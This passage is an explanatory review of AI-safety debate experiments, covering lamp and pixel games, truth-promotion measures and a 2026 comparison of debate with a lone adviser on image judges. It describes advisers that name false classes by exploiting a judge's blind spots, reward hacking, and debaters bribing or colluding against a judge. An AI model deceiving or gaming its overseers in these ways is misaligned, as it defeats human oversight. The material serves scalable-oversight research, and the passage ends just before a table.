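Suppose that each feature is a lamp, on or off with equal probability, and that each player may reveal three lamps. The players debate whether lamps 1, 2 and 3 are all on, which they are. The judge's initial estimate is 1/8. As the honest player reveals the three lamps one by one, the estimate rises to 1/4, then 1/2, then 1. The liar can only reveal irrelevant lamps, since any of the three would help its opponent. The honest player answered 1 and the liar answered 0, so the honest player gets the maximum score of 1. If lamp 2 had been off, the honest player would have revealed it, and the estimate would have dropped to 0 at once. Kovařík and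 Carey prove more generally that if each player may reveal N features, a debate leads to the truth whenever the answer depends on at most N features, because either player can then reveal everything that matters without help.

If the question is whether lamps 1 to 10 are all on, and again they are, the estimate starts at 1/1,024. The honest player reveals three lit lamps, each of which doubles the estimate, and the liar again wastes its turns on irrelevant lamps. The debate ends with an estimate of 1/128, or 0.8%, when the correct value is 1, even though the judge saw only true evidence and calculated correctly. The honest player's score is 1/128 − 127/128, about −0.98, almost the worst possible.

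This failure occurs in only one world out of 1,024, the one where all ten lamps are on. In every other world the answer is no, and the honest player wins by showing a single unlit lamp. Kovařík and Carey therefore also ask whether the number of lit lamps among the first four is odd, a question on which debate fails in every world. Until the judge has seen all four, odd and even remain equally likely, so its estimate stays at 1/2. Each player can reveal only three lamps, so either player can keep the judge in doubt by revealing none of the four. The best answer to give is then 1/2, which is off by 1/2 in every world.

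The judge goes wrong in the ten-lamp game partly because Kovařík and Carey's model has it treat the revealed lamps as if they had come up by chance. A judge who knew that the liar was choosing could infer that all ten lamps are on, since a player arguing for "no" would surely have shown an unlit lamp if there had been one. The digit judge can't make this kind of inference either, because it does not know who revealed which pixel.

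The strength of each feature matters as well as the number of relevant features. Kovařík and Carey also study questions on which every feature is a separate piece of evidence that multiplies the judge's odds by some factor. Suppose the odds start even, the true answer has twenty weak pieces of evidence that each double the odds in its favour, and the false answer has three strong pieces that each divide them by ten. All the evidence together gives odds of about 1,049 to 1 for the truth (2²⁰ divided by 10³). With three reveals each, the players show their three best pieces and the odds come to 8 to 1,000, so the judge gives the truth a probability of 0.8%. With ten reveals each, the liar runs out of strong evidence and the odds reach 1,024 to 1,000, just better than even.

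The intuition behind the pixel game is that the true label usually has more convincing pixels to support it. In a short debate, this has to hold for each side's strongest few pixels, because there isn't room to reveal the weaker evidence. It fails when the dishonest player claims a 5 is an 8, because the strongest evidence against the 8 is black pixels, which the honest player can't reveal.

A liar can also waste the honest player's turns. Kovařík and Carey construct a question in which one feature, if it has a certain improbable value, makes the answer 0 unless a second feature has an equally improbable value that cancels the first. If both features have these values and the liar reveals the first, the judge's estimate drops to 0, and the honest player must use a turn revealing the second to restore it. The liar can do the same with other pairs, and in a harsher version of the question the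 honest player needs several turns to answer a single reveal.

For some questions, the model gives a good answer long before the players have revealed everything. In one variant, each reveal shows one binary digit of a feature, and the first feature can change the answer by at most half of a total L, the second by at most a quarter, and so on. After N reveals by each player, the error is at most L divided by 2 to the power of √N, with the root rounded down, so nine reveals each bring this limit to L/8. The label of a handwritten digit depends on far more than three pixels, so the first guarantee does not cover the pixel game. However, neighbouring pixels of a stroke carry much the same information, which may explain why a few pixels are so informative.

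Kovařík and Carey also warn that if swapping the order of play changes the players' scores a great deal, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. By this test, the pixel game looks better with precommitment, where the order of play matters much less. But a small difference doesn't guarantee that a debate tracks the truth. In the ten-lamp game the order makes no difference, and the judge still ends at 0.8%.

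### What feature debate leaves out

Players in the model can reveal features but cannot make claims about them. In a debate with words, one player might say that a brown patch is a dog's ear, and the other might answer that it is the collar of a white cat. Each claim commits the player to further claims that the opponent can test, until the two disagree about something the judge can check. Kovařík and Carey think such claims are critical to whether debate works, so failures like the ten-lamp game may be less common when players can talk. In that game, an honest player could say that all ten lamps are on and invite the liar to show one that is off.

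The model also leaves out several dangers that Kovařík and Carey list. Players might bribe or threaten the judge, exploit a bug in the debate software, or collude if the rewards stop being zero-sum. One player might be much stronger than the other. A real judge may also start with a mistaken idea of which worlds are common, so failures that are rare in the model could become normal. The pixel judge is closer to this case than to the ideal one, because it learned which digits produce which pixels from a limited set of examples. Its wrong decisions could come from that imperfect learning or from the selection effects that would mislead even a perfect judge, and the 11.1% figure is not enough to tell these causes apart.

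## The game rerun with weaker players, harder pictures and no labels

In 2019, Vojta Kovařík, Anna Gajdova, David Lindner, Lukas Finnveden and Rajashree Agrawal rebuilt the pixel game at the third AI Safety Camp, a programme where small teams work on AI safety research, with Irving as their adviser. They varied the strength of the players, who had always searched equally hard in 2018, and moved the game from digits to pictures of clothing. They also used debates to train a classifier, whereas no system had learned from the debates in 2018.

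### Weaker and stronger players

The team kept the 2018 rules but let the two players reveal four, six or ten pixels between them. It also varied the number of rollouts a player runs before each move. With zero rollouts, a player picks pixels at random.

Strong players take a long time to run, so the team tested them on fewer images. The last column below gives the approximate margin of error that results, assuming a win rate of 85%.

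| Rollouts per move | Images tested | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | ±0.7 points |
| 100 | 4,000 | ±1.1 points |
| 1,000 | 400 | ±3.5 points |
| 10,000 | 100 | ±7 points |
| 100,000 | 100 | ±7 points |

The team's win rates were close to those of 2018, and the team attributes the differences to the small number of images. It also used the standard form of the tree search, which gives a slightly different bonus to rarely tried moves.

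The honest player won more often when the players could reveal more pixels, but that would probably happen even without a debate, since the judge sees more of the digit. The effect of rollouts is more informative. Both players get the same number, so extra rollouts help the liar look for misleading pixels as much as they help the honest player look for revealing ones. The honest player's win rate still rose as the search got stronger, which fits the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least in this game. The win rate dropped between 10,000 and 100,000 rollouts, but the seven-point margin of error could explain that. It is therefore unclear whether stronger players would have improved on the 88.9% win rate from 2018.

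The second player had a very large advantage when search was weak, but most of it disappeared once both players were strong. The team concludes that being able to react to the first player isn't decisive. It conjectures that the search is easier for the player who moves later because fewer moves remain.

On a digit with 150 nonzero pixels, the player choosing the last pixel of a six-pixel game has 145 options, so even 1,000 rollouts can try them all. The player choosing the fifth pixel has 146 options with 145 possible replies to each, or 21,170 combinations. Ten thousand rollouts cannot cover them all, but 100,000 can. The 2018 players used 10,000, so part of the gap between their two orders of play was probably due to the limited search. It is hard to tell from 100 images how much of the gap would remain under perfect play.

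The 2026 rerun, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, avoids this problem by using exact minimax, a search that checks every possible reply to find the best move. This is practical because the judge sees four of 36 cells, so each image has only 58,905 possible masks.

### Pictures of clothing

Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST, but its images show ten kinds of clothing, such as T-shirts, trousers and ankle boots. The honest player won somewhat less often on these images in every version of the game. The team believes the main reason is that clothing fills more of the picture than a pen stroke does, which gives players more pixels to choose from. It estimates that they have roughly ten times as many options at each move.

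That estimate is too high if it refers to single moves. An image has only 784 pixels, so a picture of clothing can have at most about five times as many pixels to choose from as a digit with 150 nonzero pixels. But the number of complete games grows much faster. Doubling the pixels from 150 to 300 multiplies the number of six-pixel games by about 67, so the same number of rollouts covers a much smaller share of them.

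The ban on revealing black pixels might also matter more for clothing. Suppose the image shows a T-shirt and the liar claims it is a pullover. The best evidence against the pullover is the black area where long sleeves would be, which the honest player can't reveal. Proving that a 5 is not an 8 is hard for the same reason. Stronger search would not remove this difficulty, so running exact search on both sets of images would help show which explanation matters more.

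### Why a win rate can mislead

The 2018 win rates don't show which answer two players would settle on if both were free to choose. The team therefore defined a stricter measure, the truth-promotion likelihood, which is the probability that a player picks the true answer when both players choose their answers optimally.

1. Take every pair of possible answers and calculate player 1's expected result when it defends one and player 2 defends the other. A certain win counts as 1 and a certain loss as −1. A coin toss decides who moves first.
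2. Arrange the results in a table, called a payoff matrix, with player 1's answers as rows and player 2's as columns.
3. Find the Nash equilibria of this table. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. A player may choose one answer every time or pick among several at random.
4. The truth-promotion likelihood is the probability of picking the true answer at the equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, it is the average over all of them.

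The team calls a debate truth-promoting if its only equilibrium is for both players to pick the true answer.

For example, suppose an image shows a 5 and the only plausible answers are 5, 6 and 8. In debates about this image, 5 beats 6, 6 beats 8, and 8 beats 5.

| Player 1 answers | Player 2 answers 5 | Player 2 answers 6 | Player 2 answers 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 6 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
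| 8 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

This game has the same structure as rock, paper, scissors. At its only equilibrium, each player picks each answer a third of the time, so the truth-promotion likelihood is 1/3. If 8 also beat 6, both players would always answer 8 and the likelihood would be 0. The 2018 scoring counts both cases as a loss for the honest player.

A more obvious measure is how often the truth beats a randomly chosen false answer, which the team calls the truth-win probability. It can be misleadingly high or low. If 8 beats every other digit and the true digit beats all the rest, the truth wins against eight of its nine rivals, or 89% of the time, but both players will answer 8. If the truth wins only 51% of its debates against each false answer, any false answer still loses to it slightly more often than it wins, so both players will tell the truth and the likelihood is 1.

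The team also warns against treating the honest player's win rate, averaged over the two orders of play, as the truth-promotion likelihood. In an extreme case where the second player always won, whatever the answers, the honest player would average 50%. But every entry in the payoff matrix would be 0, so no answer would be better than any other, and with ten digits the likelihood would be 10%.

If the players were close to perfect, the 2018 figures imply a minimum for the truth-promotion likelihood. In the six-pixel game with precommitment, the honest player won on 87.4% of images when it moved first. A perfect player would also win on those images when moving second, so the likelihood for each of them is 1, and the average over all images should be at least about 87%. Measuring the likelihood directly would take debates between all 45 pairs of digits. The team kept to the 2018 win rates,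 partly to allow comparison and partly to save computation, and left the direct measurement to future work.

The team conjectures that most reasonable uses of debate will succeed only if the truth-promotion likelihood is high. For example, a supervisor could check an untrusted answer by generating many rival answers, holding a debate against each, and rejecting the original if it loses any of them. For the image in the table, this procedure would reject all three answers, including the true one. It would keep the 8 if 8 beat both of the others.

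### Training a classifier on debate results

The team also built a small version of training by debate and used it to train an ordinary digit classifier that sees the whole image. For each training image, the program went through three steps.

1. The classifier predicts a digit.
2. Two players debate the prediction before a six-pixel judge, using 100 rollouts per move. One defends the predicted digit. The other plays without precommitment and wins if the judge answers with any other digit.
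3. If the prediction wins, the program adjusts the classifier's weights towards it. If the prediction loses, the weights stay as they are.

The program never checks a prediction against the true label. Training was stable over several runs, and the classifier's accuracy was significantly higher than the honest player's win rate in the same kind of debate. The team suggests this is probably because some of the debates' errors cancel out during training.

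A rough calculation shows how this could work. The team expects players with 100 rollouts to do little better than random ones, so suppose the pixels are random. The 2018 six-pixel judge then identifies the true digit 59.4% of the time. If its errors are spread evenly over the nine other digits, a correct prediction wins 59.4% of its debates and a wrong one about 4.5%. While the classifier is guessing at random, 59.4% of its winning predictions are correct. Once it is right 90% of the time, more than 99% of them are. The debates also reject about 40% of the correct predictions, but this only slows training.

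The judge's errors cancel out only if they are scattered. If the judge regularly mistakes a certain style of 5 for an 8, the classifier will learn to call it an 8, and nothing in the procedure will correct this. In 2018, the judge's errors formed a clear pattern only after debates. With stronger players, the truth might therefore win more debates, but the remaining errors might be harder to average out. The team expects stronger players to make the classifier significantly more accurate but lacked the computing power to test this.

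The classifier still depends on labels indirectly, because a judge of the 2018 design learns from labelled digits. With players this weak, the result mainly shows that the training loop works. Testing whether the debates add anything would require a comparison with a classifier trained directly on the judge's answers to random pixels.

A later forum post, *my personal research agenda version 1*, compares debate and consultancy as ways to train on MNIST. It reports that an asymmetric form of debate recovered about 95% "gold accuracy" and consultancy about 90%.

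### Debates that explain a classifier's decision

Kori, Glocker and Toni (2022) use the same format to explain why a classifier gave a particular answer. In *Explaining Image Classification with Visual Debates*, they first train a simplified copy of the classifier that works with a fixed set of features, each standing for a pattern in the original network's internal signals. Two small neural networks then take turns picking features of the image, one to support the classifier's answer and the other to oppose it. If the classifier has called an image a cat, one player might pick the pointy ears and the eyes, and the other the fur and the nose, which could also belong to a dog. The program marks the matching regions on the image to show users what supported the answer and what counted against it.

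On MNIST, with a vocabulary of 64 features, the accuracy of these debates rose from 52% with four steps to 94% with twenty. But the players have no information advantage, since they see only the features already picked and never the whole image. They are also meant to explain the classifier's answer, and a good explanation would count as a success even if that answer were wrong, so the results are not evidence that honest players tend to win.

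The follow-up *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025) had the two players argue for the classifier's two highest-scoring classes. For one classifier of animal faces, the outcome of the exchange matched the classifier's prediction 99% of the time, compared with 70% for Grad-CAM, a common method that produces heatmaps. The players ended in agreement on only 24% of the images. Like the 2022 version, this method relies on a simplified copy of the classifier. *Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration* (2025) criticises the 2022 version for this, because an explanation of the copy may not be faithful to the original.

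A debate can reach the right class without revealing which features matter. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) gives an artificial example in which every item shares one feature with each of two items from the opposite class. In a debate, the judge receives features from both players, so the judge and the honest player can cooperate perfectly without using informative features. Ruling out such cases would require restricting the judge's strategy or the data.

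## Two debaters compared with one adviser

The 2018 and 2019 experiments compared debate against randomly chosen pixels. They left open whether two opponents produce a better answer than one adviser who searches just as hard. The 2026 rerun of the pixel game makes that comparison. It is a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, and has not been peer reviewed. Its code, saved results and trained judges are public, as is a script that recomputes every table. This section covers the half of the study in which the judge is frozen; in the other half, the judge learns from the games it decides.

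### An adviser who picks its own answer

In the science-fiction experiments, the adviser had to defend an assigned answer that was wrong half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would be right 50% of the time, as Julian Michael explains in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Kenton and colleagues also assigned answers to their advisers.

The adviser in the 2026 study sees the whole image, picks whichever class it can make most convincing to the judge, and shows evidence for it. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum write-up of experiments on code and logic problems, calls a similar setup open consultancy: a model defends its own answer. This is closer to how developers train chatbots on human ratings than assigning the model an answer would be, since developers don't tell chatbots to argue for falsehoods. The adviser lies only if lying gets a better rating,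 so the experiment measures how often lying is its best strategy.

### The pictures, the judge and the games

The study uses MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Each dataset has ten classes. Every image is shrunk and divided into 36 square cells, and the judge sees four of them.

Each set comes in a raw and a whitened version. Whitening transforms the images of each class so that all ten classes have the same average image and no pixel is correlated with another. A classifier that only adds up weighted pixel values then can't do better than chance, so a successful classifier must use subtler patterns.

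The judge is a small convolutional network that gives each of the ten classes a probability. It was trained on true labels with four random cells visible at a time, then frozen. A second network of the same design was trained on whole images to show how well it can do when nothing is hidden.

In consultancy, the adviser tries all 58,905 possible masks for each class and finds the one for which the judge gives that class the highest probability. It then names the class with the highest of these probabilities and shows the judge the mask that produced it.

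Debate has these steps.

1. The first player names a class.
2. The two players reveal four cells between them. In the two-turn version, the first player reveals two cells and the opponent replies with two. In the four-turn version, they alternate single cells.
3. The first player's score is the probability that the judge gives to the named class. The opponent tries to make this score as low as possible.

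The opponent never names a class of its own, so it is only a critic. The first player names the class that would score highest if both sides then played perfectly. Perfect play was found by computing the judge's output on every mask of all 10,000 test images and working backwards from the end of the game.

These rules differ from those of 2018 in two ways that affect the results. In 2018, the experimenters gave the honest player the true digit. Here no player has to be honest, so the study can measure which answer a player settles on when it is free to choose. Players may also reveal any cell, including an empty one, whereas the 2018 rules banned revealing black pixels. If the judge receives only pixel values, this change doesn't help an honest player prove that a stroke is missing, because hidden cells and empty parts of a raw digit are both zeros. But the opponent can reveal an empty cell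 to waste a quarter of the judge's evidence.

A small example shows why an adviser and a debater may choose different answers. Suppose an image shows a 5, only four masks are possible, and the judge responds to each one as follows.

| Mask | Judge's probability for 5 | Judge's probability for 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.25 |

The judge is mostly reliable, but it misjudges mask A. The adviser can get 0.80 by naming 5 and showing B, or 0.85 by naming 8 and showing A, so it names 8.

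Now suppose there are two players. The first player's cells narrow the choice to either A and D or B and C, and the opponent's cells decide between the remaining two. If the first player names 8 and chooses A and D, the opponent chooses D, where 8 scores only 0.25. If it names 5 and chooses B and C, the lowest score the opponent can force is 0.70, at C. The first player therefore names 5. The opponent only had to keep the first player from reaching A, without showing that the image is a 5.

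### A dial for the players' strength

The players described so far always make the best move available. The experiments also tested weaker players, using quantilization, which the paper credits to Taylor (2016). A quantilizer chooses at random among its k best options. With k = 1 it always takes the best option, and when k covers every option it chooses completely at random.

The idea was proposed as a safeguard against reward hacking, where a system scores highly on its training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. The most extreme options are the most likely to exploit a fault in the signal, and a quantilizer can't concentrate on them. For example, an adviser with k = 589 picks at random from the best 1% of the 58,905 masks, so no mask is more than 100 times as likely as under random choice. If a random mask triggers a particular fault once in 10,000 tries, the quantilizer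 triggers it at most once in 100.

The adviser in the study plays in two steps. It first names the class whose top k masks have the highest average score, then shows the judge one of those masks at random. In the example, the results are:

- With k = 1, the class 8 scores 0.85 and the class 5 scores 0.80, so the adviser names 8.
- With k = 2, the class 8 averages 0.55 (masks A and D) and the class 5 averages 0.75 (masks B and C), so the adviser names 5.
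- With k = 4, the class 8 averages 0.35 and the class 5 averages 0.55, so the adviser again names 5.

In the last case, the adviser averages the judge's probabilities over every mask and names the class with the highest average, without selecting any evidence. This makes it a random-mask ensemble, which can be right far more often than the judge on a single mask. In the example, the judge would name 8 on one mask out of four, but the average favours 5.

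Debaters quantilize their moves, meaning that at each turn a player ranks the cells it could reveal by how good the resulting position would be for it, then picks at random from its top k. The first player still names the class with the highest expected score, because an adviser who picked its class at random would be right about 10% of the time whatever the evidence. At the weakest setting, therefore, debate and consultancy both become the same random-mask ensemble.

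A quantilizer is only a rough model of a weak player. Its own moves are partly random, but it calculates exactly how the rest of the game will go on average, including the random moves still to come. According to the paper, a person playing badly would not predict the game so exactly, and this mismatch grows with the number of turns.

### Results at full strength

The table gives accuracy in percent on the test images. The first column shows how often the judge is right on one random mask. The next three show how often the ensemble, the adviser and the first debater name the correct class. The adviser and the debaters are at full strength, and the debate has four turns. With two turns, the debate figures differ by at most about a third of a percentage point.

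| Images | One random mask | Random-mask ensemble | Consultancy | Debate | Full image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.59 | 93.53 | 90.44 | 95.30 | 99.24 |
| MNIST, whitened | 57.99 | 94.73 | 71.95 | 93.32 | 99.74 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 66.66 | 79.41 | 72.59 | 79.61 | 90.51 |
| Fashion-MNIST, whitened | 55.61 | 72.50 | 50.62 | 73.56 | 97.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.30 | 49.09 | 40.86 | 47.83 | 70.88 |
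| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.04 | 44.35 | 31.53 | 40.33 | 69.62 |

Debate beats consultancy on all six sets, by margins from 4.8 points on raw MNIST to 22.9 on whitened Fashion-MNIST. These margins are much larger than the uncertainty from the choice of test images, which is about one point at most for each figure.

The adviser does worst on whitened Fashion-MNIST, which the results on raw digits would not lead one to expect. It names the right class 50.62% of the time, less often than the judge does alone with four random cells. The adviser sees the whole image and searches every mask for the one that makes the judge most confident, but on about half of the images the judge's most confident verdict is wrong.

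The judge could be much more accurate than these figures suggest. A further test showed the judge, for each image, the mask found to make it most confident in the full-image network's answer. The judge then came within 0.2 points of that network's accuracy on the four MNIST and Fashion-MNIST sets, within 0.7 on CIFAR-10 and within 2.3 on whitened CIFAR-10. Four cells are enough to lead the judge to the right answer on nearly every image that the full-image network gets right. But four cells are often enough to lead it to a wrong answer too, and the adviser has no reason to prefer the right one.

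### Whether the opponent does more than averaging

If debate helped the judge tell truth from lies, it should be more accurate than the ensemble, which uses no opponent and no search. At full strength, debate scores higher than the ensemble on three sets, by up to 1.8 points, and lower on the other three, by up to 4.0 points.

As the search gets stronger, the adviser's accuracy falls almost steadily from the ensemble's level, by 3.1 points on raw MNIST and 22.8 points on whitened MNIST. Debate's accuracy stays close to the ensemble's throughout.

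The paper concludes that the opponent mainly works as a regulariser, a constraint that stops a search from going to extremes. The judge has seen only random masks, so training never corrected its behaviour on the rare masks that a strong adviser seeks out. Since the opponent controls half of the cells, the first player can't assemble one of those masks, just as it couldn't reach mask A in the example. In the theory of debate, an opponent provides a larger benefit by letting a judge settle questions that it could not settle with any single adviser. The theory also assumes that the judge considers who chose the evidence and why, whereas this judge treats every mask as a random sample.

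One objection is that the comparison in the table favors debate, because full strength is the adviser's worst setting. The next table therefore compares each method at its best strength, using equally strong players for debate. Selection accuracy is how often the named class is the true one, and judge accuracy is how often the judge's own top class is the true one. Debate again has four turns.

| Images | Selection, consultancy | Selection, debate | Judge, consultancy | Judge, debate |
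|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.58 | 95.43 | 90.44 | 89.86 |
| MNIST, whitened | 94.73 | 95.65 | 79.46 | 75.76 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.58 | 80.06 | 76.71 | 77.40 |
| Fashion-MNIST, whitened | 72.50 | 75.37 | 63.17 | 64.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.11 | 49.40 | 44.35 | 42.88 |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 44.39 | 44.92 | 35.93 | 33.34 |

Debate still has higher selection accuracy on every set, but its lead is under one point on four of them and at most 2.9 points overall. The adviser does best at or very near zero strength, where it is effectively the ensemble.

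Leads of under one point mean little because the figures come from a single trained judge per set. Accuracy also depends heavily on the judge. A side experiment in the same post used a network with a different architecture, trained on random masks of the whitened Fashion-MNIST images, and the ensemble made from that network was right 64.57% of the time, compared with 72.50% in the table.

The gain on raw MNIST is harder to dismiss. Accuracy rises from 93.53% with the ensemble to 95.43% with debate, which removes about three in ten of the ensemble's errors. If the opponent only held the first player back, accuracy should rise no higher than the ensemble's, so something in the exchange probably adds information on these images. The gain on whitened Fashion-MNIST is larger in percentage points, but it closes only about an eighth of the gap between the ensemble and the full-image network.

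Comparing best settings also gives consultancy an advantage that a supervisor wouldn't have, because finding the adviser's best strength required the true labels. With a more capable system, the supervisor may not be able to control how hard it searches. Moving from the best setting to full strength lowers selection accuracy by 3.1 to 22.8 points for the adviser, compared with 0.1 to 4.6 points for debate. Debate may therefore be useful to a supervisor who can't adjust the adviser, even if it adds little to a well-adjusted one.

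The ensemble also casts some doubt on the 2018 result. Irving and colleagues did not average their judge's answers over many random sets of pixels. On MNIST in the 2026 study, such averaging raises the judge's accuracy from 60.59% to 93.53%. The two games use different evidence and scoring, so the 2026 figures can't be applied to the 2018 game, but averaging might have brought the 2018 judge close to the 88.9% it reached with debate, without any debaters.

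### Selection accuracy and judge accuracy

In the last table, debate has higher selection accuracy than consultancy on all six sets, but consultancy has higher judge accuracy on four.

The opponent chooses half of the cells the judge sees, aiming to lower the judge's confidence in the class the first player named. When that class is correct, half of the judge's evidence has been chosen to make the correct answer look less likely. The first player still does best by naming the true class, because a false one would do even worse. On whitened MNIST, the first player in a full-strength debate names the right digit 93.32% of the time, while the judge's own top choice at the end of those games is right only 75.76% of the time.

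The players' strength also affected the two measures differently. With a stronger opponent, the first player named the true class more often on all six sets in the two-turn game and on five of the six in the four-turn game, but the judge's accuracy fell. Making the first player stronger raised the judge's accuracy.

On five of the six sets, judge accuracy under consultancy first rises with the adviser's strength, as the adviser gets better at finding informative cells, and then falls as it starts to exploit the judge's blind spots. Accuracy on these sets peaks between 78% and 95% of the way to full strength. On raw MNIST, accuracy keeps rising up to full strength. In the four-turn debate, by contrast, judge accuracy is highest at full strength on every set. The same is true of the two-turn debate except on raw Fashion-MNIST and whitened CIFAR-10, where accuracy is less than 0.3 points higher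 with weaker debaters.

The paper uses selection accuracy as its main measure because it describes the answers a system gives after training, when no judge is present. This fits the original plan for debate, in which users take a system's answer without holding a debate. Most text experiments report judge accuracy instead. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues that this is the wrong measure for alignment and proposes one based on the difference between the agents' scores. But if the aim is to help a person make a decision on the spot, judge accuracy is the measure that matters, and an opponent who fills half of the page with distractions is a real drawback.

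This makes it hard to compare the image results with the text results. In the science-fiction debates, the experimenters assigned the answers, so there was no selection accuracy to measure, and debate's ten-point advantage was in human judges' accuracy. The image study's closest equivalent, judge accuracy at each method's best strength, shows no consistent advantage for debate.

Debate may also look worse on judge accuracy because only four cells are revealed. The authors suggest trying a game in which the first player reveals three cells and the opponent one. They don't favour giving debate more cells than consultancy, because a good method should do better with the same amount of information.

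### How far the result carries

The ensemble does well here because random cells of a picture usually point to the right class. In the side experiment, averaging over only 256 random masks gave 64.36% on whitened Fashion-MNIST, nearly the same as averaging over all 58,905. According to the study, other tasks will probably be different. Random lines from a book will rarely answer a particular question about it, and an average over many such lines might lean towards a wrong answer. A supervisor would then need someone to search for the relevant passage. Protection against a misleading search would matter more there than in this game, where random evidence works almost as well as a search, but the study can't show whether debate would provide that protection.

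Experiments on text offer some support for this. Arnesen and colleagues found that judges answered questions about long passages more accurately when the debaters had trained to win debates, but found no such improvement when a lone consultant had trained to persuade. In both settings, more pressure to convince the judge did not reliably help when there was no opponent. But Arnesen's models learned to argue in words, and a language-model judge may have quite different weaknesses from a small image classifier.

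An adviser's opportunity to deceive also varies between the image sets. The paper recommends that researchers check whether an adviser's best strategy is dishonest before they compare the two methods. If honesty already gets the best score, an opponent has little deception to prevent. Raw MNIST is a weak test by this standard, because the full-strength adviser names the true digit on nine images out of ten. On whitened Fashion-MNIST and both CIFAR-10 sets, it names a false class on at least about half of the images.

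The two largest gaps between debate and consultancy both come from the whitened datasets, which are better understood as artificial tasks than as harder versions of the same photographs. The whitening transformation depends on an image's class, so applying it requires the true labels, even for test images. It may leave traces that reveal the class to a network able to detect them. Whitening was meant to remove easy cues, but the full-image network's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST rises from 90.51% to 97.00% after whitening.

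The judge is also limited by its size. It is a small network that takes in four cells at once and cannot follow an exchange, and the paper does not rule out that larger judges looking at more complex pictures would make better use of an opponent. The paper also distinguishes between a judge that lacks evidence and one that lacks computing power. A judge with unlimited computing power could work out every possible argument from the cells alone, so hearing the arguments would not help it. Arguments help a judge that has the evidence but can't do all the reasoning, so debate might help most on tasks of that kind. The code and logic experiments in *When does debate help a weak judge?* are closer to this case, because a critic there gives its reasons for accepting or rejecting an answer that a weaker judge has trouble checking.

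## Judges trained on the debates they decide

In the frozen-judge experiments, the judge learned from random evidence and stopped learning before any player tried to mislead it. The other half of the 2026 study uses a judge that keeps learning from the games it decides. Researchers disagree about whether this is a fair test of debate.

Irving and colleagues froze their judge because training it on debates requires someone who already knows the right answers. For their wider plan, they suggest training a model to predict people's verdicts, since people can't judge every debate. But this model would learn what a person would decide, which may not be the truth. They also think that people might become better judges with practice.

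The 2026 researchers start from debate theory, in which the judge's only weakness is limited computing power. The frozen judge also had blind spots, and the opponent seemed to help mainly by keeping the first player away from them, a benefit that could disappear with a better judge. Training the judge removes as many blind spots as its size allows, so any advantage debate still has more probably comes from what the opponent shows.

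Both arguments can be right, because they concern different questions. A frozen judge is closer to a supervisor who can't be taught the answers, while a trained judge helps explain why debate works when it does. The 2026 researchers accept that their setup is unrealistic, because real judging depends on people or on models that imitate them. They think training can improve such judges only to a limited extent without creating new alignment problems.

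The true labels are needed only during training, since the judge is tested on new images. A supervisor could train a judge on questions with known answers and then use it on others. But the test digits are no harder than the training digits, so the experiment can't show whether the judge's skill would carry over to harder questions.

### The training loop

The pictures and the basic game are the same as before: the judge sees four of 36 cells. One training step runs as follows.

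1. The program takes a batch of 128 training images.
2. For each image, the players search for their best play against the judge in its current state.
3. They reveal the four cells that this play calls for.
4. The judge gives each of the ten classes a probability, and the program adjusts the judge's weights once to raise the probability of the true class.
5. The next batch starts with the adjusted judge, so the players' best plays may have changed.

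The judge goes through the training images ten times. The players learn nothing, because they search each image afresh. With only one learner, training can't fall into a cycle in which two learners keep undoing each other's progress, and the researchers report no instability. Because the players don't learn, they also can't forget how to expose lies, a danger that Irving and colleagues described for trained debaters.

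Checking every mask after every adjustment would be too slow, so the players search only a sample. Each method uses 1,296 judge evaluations per image. In consultancy, the adviser compares 1,296 random masks. In a two-turn debate, the first player considers 36 random pairs of cells, and the opponent considers 36 random replies to each. In a four-turn debate, each player considers six random cells per turn (6⁴ = 1,296). These samples cover about 2.2% of the masks in consultancy, 0.37% of the possible two-turn games and 0.09% of the four-turn games, so these players are much weaker than the perfect players who faced the frozen judge.

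The debate judge receives the cells from each turn separately, so it can tell which player revealed them. To measure how much this helps, the researchers also trained control judges that receive the four cells in a random order.

### When the opponent names an answer

The researchers compared three scoring rules. Here p(a) is the judge's score for the first player's class and p(b) its score for the opponent's.

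| Rule | When the opponent names a class | First player's result |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism only | Never | p(a) |
| Early rival | After the first player's claim, before any cells | p(a) − p(b) |
| Late rival | After all four cells | p(a) − p(b) |

The opponent tries to make the first player's result as low as possible. The frozen-judge games used the criticism rule, which makes attacking easy because the opponent can cast doubt on a correct answer without defending a better one. As a result, the judge may have too little confidence in the first player.

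The early rule was meant to fix this, but it fails. Suppose the image clearly shows a 5 and the first player names 5. If the opponent names 8, it will probably lose, because p(5) will be higher than p(8). If it also names 5, the result is p(5) − p(5), which is zero whatever the cells show. The opponent therefore names 5, and neither player then has any reason to prefer one cell to another.

On MNIST, the judges trained under this rule without seeing the claims were right only about 58% of the time, slightly less often than the frozen judge on random cells (60.59%). The first player still named the right digit on 88.6% to 93.8% of images, because the opponent could have beaten a false digit by naming the true one. The rule therefore still rewards good answers, but someone deciding from the revealed cells would learn little from the debate.

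The researchers advise against forcing the players to give different answers. With open-ended questions, there is no reliable way to measure whether two answers really differ, and trying to enforce a difference could cause new problems in training. The original debate game also lets both players give the same answer.

Under the late rule, the opponent names a class only after all the cells are visible, so it can't fix the result at zero in advance. It names whichever class has the highest score. If the judge gives 0.35 to 5 and 0.50 to 8, the opponent names 8 and the first player gets −0.15. If 5 has the highest score, the best the opponent can do is name 5 and hold the result to zero. The first player therefore needs cells that keep 5's score highest, while the opponent tries to lift any other class above it. This resembles the 2018 game without precommitment, in which the liar could also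 change its target during play. The researchers recommend the late rule for more realistic debates, although it did not give the best results in their tests.

### Judges that do not see the claim

In the first set of experiments, the judge sees only the cells, as in 2018. The table gives accuracy in percent on MNIST.

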